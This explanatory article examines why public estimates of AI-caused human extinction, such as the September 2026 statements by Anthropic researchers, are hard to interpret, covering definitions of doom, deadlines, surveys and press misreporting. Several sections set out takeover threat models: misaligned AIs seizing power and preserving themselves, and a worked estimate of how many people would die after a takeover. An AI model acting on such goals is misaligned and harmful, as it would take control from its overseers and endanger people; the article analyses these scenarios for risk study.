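# Why public predictions of human extinction from AI are hard to evaluate

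## What have AI researchers and executives said about human extinction?

In September 2026 two researchers set off an international argument about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Evan Hubinger, who still led a research team there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Other scientists and executives had voiced such fears since at least 2023, while colleagues of equal standing called the danger remote or the probability estimates meaningless. The speakers often had different outcomes and periods in mind, and several gave no probability.

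### The statements of September 2026

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reprinted his post, which said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and a self-improving system would design its own successors. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He was reporting what other people believe is possible, and he gave no probability.

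Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the post the same night. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His estimate concerned future systems. The British radio station Gaydio reported that he called the risk from present models low and worried about AI that uses its abilities to build a smarter version of itself. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how such a system would kill everyone.

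Two more Anthropic researchers backed them. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks stressed he was writing in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that the senior ones worry most. The words in parentheses cover outcomes that some people survive. Joe Benton, the other researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

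Coxon's post had over 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and more than 150 million by 10 September according to Fortune's Forlini (2026). Earlier resignations with much the same message reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing: Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, and a belief can spread simply because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence for or against the claim.

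Politicians reacted within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and in Britain Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for an international treaty. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that the posts had shocked her but could partly be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic declined to comment. Coxon responded to this suspicion in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes him more credible, though he kept a stake in OpenAI, but it doesn't make Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, more credible. A financial motive would be a reason to check the claim, but it wouldn't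 prove the claim false. The Axios editors who relayed the posts called them "self-evidently scary" and, in the same sentence, "impossible to validate or appraise".

### What "doom" covers

AI insiders share estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI ends in disaster. These estimates are hard to evaluate partly because they use the term differently. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), some insiders mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

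Researchers who study such risks use narrower terms. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control over the future. Disempowerment, or AI takeover, means that AI systems control the future instead of people, whether or not people survive. Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's probability for extinction should be no higher than their probability for existential catastrophe, and it may be much lower. For example, someone with a p(doom) of 20% could put the probability of extinction at 19% or at 1%.

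Hubinger's figure is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability, which need not be based on counted cases. A motor insurer can calculate a 10% risk from accident records, but no comparable records exist for superintelligence. Researchers who collect credences about extinction have recruited domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts, as Hubinger would be in such a study, take part because they know the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, but on questions that were answered within months or a few years.

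### Earlier statements and their figures

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known early warning, a single sentence, in late May 2023. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, declaring that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI. The statement gives no probability or date, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it.

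Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has given several estimates of AI risk, but not always for the same outcome. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Later that year, after leaving Google so that he could speak freely, he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at roughly 10%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In 2025, again on CBS, he estimated the chance of AI taking control away from people. TechSpot reported his estimate as 10 to 20%, while Fortune quoted a much wider range from the same interview: "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%".

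On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable", then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) starts from that second remark. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which mistakenly credits Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, reports that Hinton also said in the interview that a figure of only 1% would be silly. He also said that the danger might arrive within ten years or less, though he had once thought it would take 30 to 50. If nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, it is hard to see what rules out 1%, unless he meant that giving so low a figure would require more knowledge than anyone has.

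Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe "is really just making a wild guess", as quoted by Scribner. In an October interview with the *Guardian*, he kept to 10 to 20% for extinction in the coming decades but explained, according to 凤凰网, that he was not predicting anything. He wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might really happen, and argued that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

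Company heads have given even less precise figures. Scribner lists Elon Musk's p(doom) as about 20%, without giving a period or defining doom. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about p(doom) at an Axios conference in 2025 and replied, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He gave the other 75% to things going really well. These figures leave no room for an outcome in between, which suggests that he was speaking roughly. He did not say that the 25% was the chance of extinction, and TechRadar took it to include gross misuse of AI and threats to the systems that hold a society together, as well as existential risks.

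Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. In a statement that week, which Axios quoted, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that after that "most people could die". He gave no percentage. His forecast of losing control was conditional, and he described mass death only as a possibility. Even that worst case falls short of extinction, since he wrote "most people" rather than everyone.

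### Those who reject the warnings or the numbers

Scribner contrasts the two extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and another pioneer of neural networks, wrote on X that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun clearly considers the risk low, but he gave no probability or period for either danger, so readers can't tell whether he puts the chance of doom at one in a hundred or one in a million.

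Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's 10% figure irresponsible and said it had no basis in science. He was speaking on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, on 23 September 2026, according to the South Korean outlet NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026). He argued that a claim does not become scientific because a scientist makes it, and that Hinton's earlier predictions had all failed. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called forecasts of doom hurtful. Huang has a commercial interest too, since AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips.

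Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, has no such obvious stake. Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) carried his interview with the news agency AFP, in which he called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" and said the situation was still controllable, though he wanted governments to regulate AI. Abbass, Huang and Hinton disagree less about the percentages than they seem to, since Hinton himself calls them guesses. But if 10% is unscientific because nobody has data, then so is 0.01%. Neither Huang nor Abbass offered a figure.

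### Why some expect extinction and others do not

People who take the risk of extinction seriously reason roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and AI that speeds up AI research could get them there quickly. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that reliably match ours; developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Marks wrote in the thread that Nolan quotes. Staying in operation and gaining control would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might try to do both without any malice. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which might work out that getting rid of people would do it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an AI out of control could spread new pathogens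 or trick people into starting a nuclear war. An obedient AI could also be dangerous in the hands of terrorists or a hostile government, and Russell expects such misuse to be the greater risk for the next year or two.

Sceptics reject different steps of this argument. Some doubt that today's methods will lead to systems more capable than people. Others expect very capable systems but think engineers and governments will control them. Still others can imagine AI causing serious accidents, or even taking control, without killing everyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. All of these sceptics can accept that finding, and so can Hubinger and Russell, because they are worried about later systems.

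Hinton concedes part of the sceptics' case. In Ma's account, he says a really smart AI would realise that people who ask for less carbon dioxide want a better world to live in. He is still worried because current systems prioritise achieving their immediate goal over human well-being. When critics ask how exactly everyone would die, Russell replies that chimpanzees could not have listed the ways in which humans might wipe them out. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed scenario as proof of safety, but it also makes the claim of extinction harder to test, because refuting one route to extinction does not rule out the unnamed ones.

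### Possibility, probability and priority

Some of the speakers assert only that extinction is possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in May 2026 of a "non-zero chance", as quoted in NDTV's headline *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Coxon's "could" and Hinton's "not inconceivable" are claims of the same strength. A speaker can support such a claim by describing one way extinction could happen that nothing known rules out, while a critic has to rule out every way it could happen. This makes the claim easy to defend, but it settles little because many terrible events have a chance above zero.

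Hubinger's claim that extinction has a probability above 10% within a decade needs a defined outcome, a period, and a reason to prefer that figure to nearby ones. An argument that extinction is possible does not provide that reason. Suppose extinction requires four steps, and a person estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gives each step 60% arrives at 13% for the whole, while someone who gives each step 20% arrives at 0.16%. Their answers differ by a factor of about 80, even though both can accept the same account of how extinction might happen.

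The signers of the 2023 statement claimed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies made the same claim in July 2026 when they called for tools to slow AI development. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in making it that October, when they asked for a global body to contain AI. The claim rests on the size of the loss, whether anything would reduce the risk, and the drawbacks of the remedy, including the attention it takes from other dangers. It does not need a precise probability, because with about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. But a high probability does not by itself justify any particular remedy. Coxon reports that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well and carry on because they believe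 no one else will act responsibly. A critic of that policy can accept the 10% estimate but has to dispute the belief about rivals.

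## What does a "10% chance of extinction" mean?

A forecast of extinction needs to specify the outcome, its cause, the time period, and what people will do to prevent it. Most speakers specify one or two of these. Hubinger specified more than most by naming both an outcome and a period. But he wrote ">10%", which could mean 11% or 90%, and he didn't say in the post what he assumed about future safeguards.

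### Which outcome, and what counts as AI

An estimate can be several times higher or lower depending on which outcome it covers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" and, in April 2024, a risk of "more than 50%, of the existential threat". These estimates are compatible if the existential threat includes futures that people survive, though Hinton may also have been speaking loosely.

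In 2023, one alignment researcher gave separate estimates for several versions of the question: a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in those ten years. Takeover accounted for 11 of the 20 percentage points, and the rest came from other causes, such as more destructive wars once AI has sped up technology. The researcher could have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as their p(doom), but none of these is the probability that everyone dies. The researcher also said they gave different numbers on different days, perhaps 33% on one and 66% on another, and asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

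Writers also define the technical terms differently. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses four approaches to defining that term. Defining it as extinction gives a useful concept, she writes, but misses other outcomes that worry analysts at least as much. Another approach is to define it by how much value the future loses, which requires choosing between the value actually lost and the value one could have expected beforehand. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI, and he tells his readers so, which few writers do. In an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss such risks, about 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. Someone who thinks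 AI will almost certainly take control but will probably let people live could therefore report a p(doom) of 5% or 95%, depending on whether they count disempowerment.

Writers cause confusion when they collect figures from speakers who use different conventions. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10 to 25%. But his 25% was for things going "really, really badly". A tighter definition would help. Extinction is easy to recognise, at least in principle, but wider outcomes are hard to define. A forecasting researcher who posts as Jhrosenberg reports struggling to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and struggling even more with the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

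A forecast of extinction from AI may not make clear what would count as AI causing it. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes his title from Marks's post and asks what could be as bad as extinction, and then what the hazard is. If someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone, the virus is the direct hazard, and AI has made it cheaper or brought it forward. Someone who counts that as extinction from AI will give a higher figure than someone who has only runaway systems in mind. Benthall adds that whether such a virus is feasible is a question for other sciences, and that AI researchers have no special authority on it. That is a fair point about viruses, but it has less force against the fear that AI itself would dominate people, though Benthall would leave that question to social scientists rather than AI researchers.

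### By when, and assuming what

Some people give no deadline. According to the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us, and many others also use the term for nuclear war or climate change. A 10% chance of extinction within the next million years would alarm few people. Deadlines also change when people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four.

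The conditions attached to a prediction matter at least as much. Bensinger and colleagues set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That claim doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build it, or by when. Suppose two people both accept the claim and put the chance of extinction at 90% if superintelligence is built this way. If one thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening within the decade and the other thinks there is an 80% chance, their overall figures are 9% and 72%.

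The same goes for assumptions about safeguards. The researcher who put the chance of takeover at 22% was allowing for realistic efforts to prevent it, and would have said perhaps 50% if nobody made any policy effort. Hubinger's sentence contains no such condition, so it is most naturally read as his estimate all things considered, with whatever safeguards he expects people to put in place. Maxwell's report in SFist summarised him as giving a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", which turns the estimate into a warning about what happens if nobody acts. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an earlier survey of MIRI's researchers and people who had recently left OpenAI, asked two differently worded questions because of a related problem. Someone who thought AI would stay dangerous even after an enormous effort on safety research might attribute less of the risk to a lack of such research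 than to misaligned AI.

Two people can agree on a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and share almost none of the beliefs behind it. One may think superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in that time and would certainly kill everyone, while the other is certain it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. If a company announced superintelligence tomorrow, the first person's estimate would jump to 100% and the second's would stay at 10%. The first person will want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while the second may be more interested in making it safer.

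### What 59 specialists had in mind

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, answered a survey question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

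The question joins two outcomes with an "or", and it does not mention AI. Respondents' comments show how differently they took the second outcome:

- One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future a bad one.
- Another would not speak of disempowerment as long as people's considered preferences still did much to shape what happens, even if present-day humans had disappeared.
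- A third reserved the word for a future in which humanity has lost control and hardly any of its values survive. Deliberately handing over to a successor species that shared many of those values would not count, even if the successors were AIs.
- A fourth thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and had mostly been thinking of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. This respondent also wondered how far most of us control what we do with our time even now.

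So part of the spread between 5% and 95% comes from people using words differently and part from real disagreement about the future. Each person gave one number for both outcomes together, so nobody can separate the two parts or work out the group's median for extinction alone. That median should be no higher than 25%.

We also can't work out a ten-year risk from this figure. A 25% risk by 2100 would be about 4% per decade if it were spread evenly over the 74 years, but many of the people who gave these estimates probably expect the danger to come early. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033.

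When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas that, by the commenter's estimate, represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The commenter also complained that guests had been given memos written by prominent members of the cluster. The organisers accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter noted that people who expect advanced AI to be far off seldom become leaders in AI safety, and that people who work on AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

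These objections are good reasons not to present 25% as what experts believe, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the spread of estimates. Even people whom the organisers chose partly for thinking alike gave estimates from 5% to 95%, so a more varied group would probably disagree at least as much.

### How 35% becomes 9%

The discussion of the survey also contains an unusually clear case of one person holding several figures at once. A researcher there put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Asked about extinction, the researcher mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, published in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt guesses that if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die. Multiplying gives

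0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or just under 9%, for takeover followed by extinction. Using the average death toll instead, a typical person alive today has about an 18% chance of dying as a result of a takeover. Without changing any belief, the researcher could tell one journalist "35%" and another "9%", and both figures might appear in print as a p(doom).

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reaches 25%. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. These AIs flagrantly go against their developers' intentions, and no other group of people controls them. Most of the danger after a takeover comes from industry. AIs that expanded their factories and power plants as fast as possible would make the Earth uninhabitable unless they had some reason to keep people alive. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay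 the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for people might lead the AIs to spare them.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least this slight concern, whether from their own preferences or because someone else with power rewards them for it, and a 20% chance that it isn't enough. That leaves a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that this concern alone spares people. After some adjustments, including one for AIs that care much more, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead, and another 5% for killing during the takeover itself, provided that industry has not already killed everyone. The total is a little under 25%.

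The estimate depends mostly on the 85% figure, which others dispute. One reader who found the reasoning sensible could not go above 10 to 15% for the chance that AIs would care about humans even a little. If AIs without such concern kill everyone, that reader's figure for extinction given takeover would be around 85%, and the 9% would become about 30%. A reply to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputes that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and that people often show this kind of restraint. Neither side can test its view on an AI of the relevant kind.

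Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He imagines most deaths coming within a few years, but the last ones possibly much later. The 9% product is therefore the chance that a takeover happens in the next ten years and causes extinction within 300 years of it. The chance that a takeover kills everyone by 2036, which is the kind of claim Hubinger made, must be lower.

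Greenblatt also excludes cases where humanity makes an informed decision to die out or to turn itself into something very different, and cases where people agree to become digital copies of their own minds. He does count people as dead if AIs copy or drastically alter them against their will. The product omits extinction without a takeover, for instance through an engineered pandemic, and including it would raise the total. His 25% is for takeovers in general, while the 35% is for early ones. Early takeovers might be deadlier, since he thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to have to kill people to secure their position. The calculation is precise enough to distinguish 35% from 9%, but too rough for comparing this researcher's 9% with someone else's 10%.

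### What the public hears

All these figures are credences. A percentage can also come from a set procedure, and Harford describes one for AI risk, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. They estimate a less than 5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050. A procedure does not make a forecast right, but outsiders can check how accurate this one is on smaller losses that people will live to observe. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% that way, and most people who read it could not know that.

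Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Dean Valentine (2026) tries to explain the difference in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. He writes that among people used to talking this way, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means something like "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Everyone else mostly encounters probabilities that come from well-understood methods, as in rain forecasts, polls and the odds for an operation. When an AI researcher gives a number about AI, they assume it was produced the same way and give it as much weight.

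Valentine asks readers to imagine a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI researchers, because the adviser could have calculated the risk but didn't. Still, it shows that people can be misled by an estimate even when the person giving it believes it.

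In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that people should stop giving these numbers, because stating a probability implies expertise and evidence that don't exist here. Epidemiologists debating COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold also points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. This argument is weaker. Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and calls the same 10% "not unreasonable", so youth does not explain the figure. If the field has no track record, older researchers lack one too. Shendruk also objects to the lack of evidence, calling the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and saying that the public has to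 trust the source because there is no method to trust.

Defenders of such numbers reply that a probability need only be a report of what someone believes. The researcher who gave half a significant figure said the numbers were meant to communicate a belief, and did not claim to have a calibrated model behind them. Numbers also have practical advantages over words. Two people who both speak of a "serious risk" may not notice that one means 0.1% and the other 30%, and a person who gives several numbers can check whether they fit together, as the takeover example shows. Gold agrees that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing beliefs and revising them when new information comes in, but he objects to announcing them in public.

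This defence addresses the accusation that researchers are pretending to have a scientific model. It doesn't answer Valentine, who accepts that the number is a sincere report and is concerned with how listeners interpret it. A convention about what "10%" means only works between people who share it, which excludes most of the audience for a post seen by millions. It is easy to believe that some readers misunderstood Hubinger, but neither Valentine nor Gold offers a study of how readers understood the figure, so the extent of the misunderstanding is unknown.

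### What a speaker could say instead

Valentine offers four remedies and finds a fault in each. A speaker can explain, before giving the number, that no good models exist and that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, but people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation. A phrase such as "a small but serious chance" can be quoted intact, but it doesn't give the estimate. Citing the median from a survey of researchers is factually correct, but it doesn't give the speaker's own view. It can also mislead if the speaker doesn't describe who took part, as the Summit's 25% would. Finally, the speaker can decline to give a number and say only that the risk is far too high, but Valentine thinks this conveys hardly anything. Gold would presumably settle for this if the speaker also explained how things could go wrong.

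The first remedy loses the least information, and it works better if the speaker also names the outcome, the period and the conditions. The researcher with the 35% estimate might say: "I'd guess there's about a one-in-three chance that AI takes over in the next ten years, even with the precautions I expect. If it does, I'd guess there's a one-in-four chance that nobody is left a few centuries later. No tested model supports either number, and people who know the subject give both higher and lower ones." A listener could then ask about the takeover, the deaths or the precautions separately, and a critic would know which of the two guesses to dispute. However, three sentences are too long for a headline, which has room for about ten words.

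## How does the press report these warnings?

Most reporters who covered the warnings of September 2026 copied Hubinger's percentage correctly. They were less careful about who had said what, which outcome the speaker meant, and by when it might happen. Some of their changes make a warning sound worse and others make it sound weaker, so readers who try to judge the prediction end up judging a claim that nobody made.

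### Changed outcomes

Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute post announcing forecasts made by AI models, reports this as a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades. In that sentence, he mentioned neither extinction nor a time period. The institute runs forecasting tournaments, so it might have been expected to notice the difference. The post does link to Axios' report of what he said, so readers can check.

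The change also distorts the post's comparison of Amodei's 25% with an expert panel's 2%. The panel's figure is the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so treating Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction makes his estimate seem at least twelve times the panel's. If his "really, really badly" includes futures in which institutions collapse but few people die, he and the panel could agree about the chance of mass death. Scribner's phrase, "a catastrophic outcome", is closer to what Amodei said.

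Something similar happened to Paul Christiano's warning that people would lose control of superintelligence and that most of them could then die. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline mentions only extinction, but a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it.

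Within about a day, news outlets had worded Anthropic's warning to investors in several different ways. The company was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and had drafted a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* narrows advanced AI to Anthropic's own AI and replaces "catastrophic or existential risks" with the end of humanity. The headline of AFP's *米アンソロピック、IPO目論見書でAIの「人類壊滅リスク」警告* (2026) puts quotation marks around a Japanese phrase that means roughly "risk of humanity's annihilation".

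Small omissions can weaken a claim just as much. The Straits Times (2026) ran the Reuters story under the same title, with a photo caption in which Hubinger estimates a greater than 10% probability that AI "could kill humans" within the next decade. The caption leaves out "all", and without that word the probability is 100%, because self-driving cars have already killed people. Scribner opened by writing that researchers had "acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. A 0.1% chance is also non-zero, and Hubinger's estimate was at least a hundred times higher. However, the verb "acknowledged" strengthens the claim by implying that it is true.

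### Changed deadlines and speakers

Coxon wrote that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Despite the similar wording, Coxon's period ends in about four years and Hubinger's ends in September 2036.

Axios opened its first report by merging three Anthropic researchers' warnings into one, that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The researchers' exact words followed directly below, so readers could see the difference. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) gave readers less chance to see it, since it took the merged version from Axios and reported that all three had warned of everyone dying "before the decade is over". The news aggregator AInauten lists a *Guardian* headline with the same deadline, "Anthropic researchers say AI could cause human extinction by 2030".

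Shendruk made the same change to Hubinger's deadline, which also alters the size of the risk. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4% would fall in the first four. Putting the full 10% in those four years more than doubles the risk per year. In 2031, people may also think Hubinger's ten-year period has ended when more than five years of it remain.

Other outlets mixed up the speakers:

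- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, correctly converted Hubinger's decade into a year but attributed the warning to Coxon, who had worked on pretraining rather than safety.
- The South Korean outlet Financial News' *More Than a 10% Chance Humanity Will Be Extinct Within 10 Years* (2026) attached Hubinger's figure to the researcher who resigned.
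- Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, put quotation marks around a phrase that joins Coxon's "could kill us all" to something like Hubinger's period.
- The South African site Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher, though he still worked there.
- Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press (AP) explainer, referred to "two former Anthropic safety researchers". If he meant Coxon and Hubinger, one had not left and the other had not worked on safety.

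Together these errors merge two people into one safety researcher who put the risk above 10% and quit over it. Such a researcher would be a better witness than either Coxon or Hubinger. Coxon quit, but gave no probability and was describing what colleagues believe. Hubinger did give a probability, but he stayed in his job, partly because he thinks Anthropic is trying its best.

Raw Story applied the label "whistleblower" to all three researchers. People usually expect a whistleblower to reveal hidden facts, but these three mostly gave opinions. Coxon did disclose that senior people voice more fear in private than in public. Winnerman (2026) went further in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, telling readers that the people building superintelligence "have already calculated the odds". Nobody has described such a calculation, and Hubinger introduced his figure with "I personally think".

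### Ten headlines compared

Some outlets avoided most of these problems by claiming less. PBS (2026) carried AP's first report, which had a headline about a resignation and the dangers of AI development and opened with AI's potential to escape human control. Brown (2026), writing for Scripps News, attributed the claim to "some researchers" in the headline, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and gave no figure there or in the summary. Other outlets put the number in the headline, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The table compares what readers would learn from the headline alone in ten reports from 9 to 17 September.

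| Outlet | Whose warning | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Anthropic insiders | none | none |
| PBS, from AP | a researcher who resigned | none | none |
| CBS News | an Anthropic researcher | more than 10% | none |
| SFist, by Maxwell | an Anthropic researcher | 10% | 10 years |
| Tom's Hardware | an Anthropic safety researcher | more than 10% | 10 years |
| The Guardian, as listed by AInauten | Anthropic researchers | none | 2030 |
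| Novara Media, by Williamson | an Anthropic researcher | none | a decade |
| HotHardware, by Leong | a safety researcher who quit | none | 2036 |
| Financial News | a researcher who resigned | more than 10% | 10 years |
| Scripps News, by Brown | some researchers | none | none |

Ten headlines can't represent all the coverage, but the deadline varies even among these. It is 2030 in one and about 2036 in five. All ten rightly attribute the warning to someone, but none mentions that other scientists disagree.

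The word "could" makes the CBS and Tom's Hardware headlines ambiguous in another way. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans is a chance that AI becomes able to do it. Someone might think AI will almost certainly have that ability by 2036 and still give only a 1% chance that AI uses it. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI will actually kill everyone, but the ambiguity started with his own post, which puts "could kill all humans" right before ">10%".

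Tom's Hardware joked that the odds were "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". The comparison treats a personal guess and a football team's odds as the same kind of number.

### Personal views, dissent and reasons

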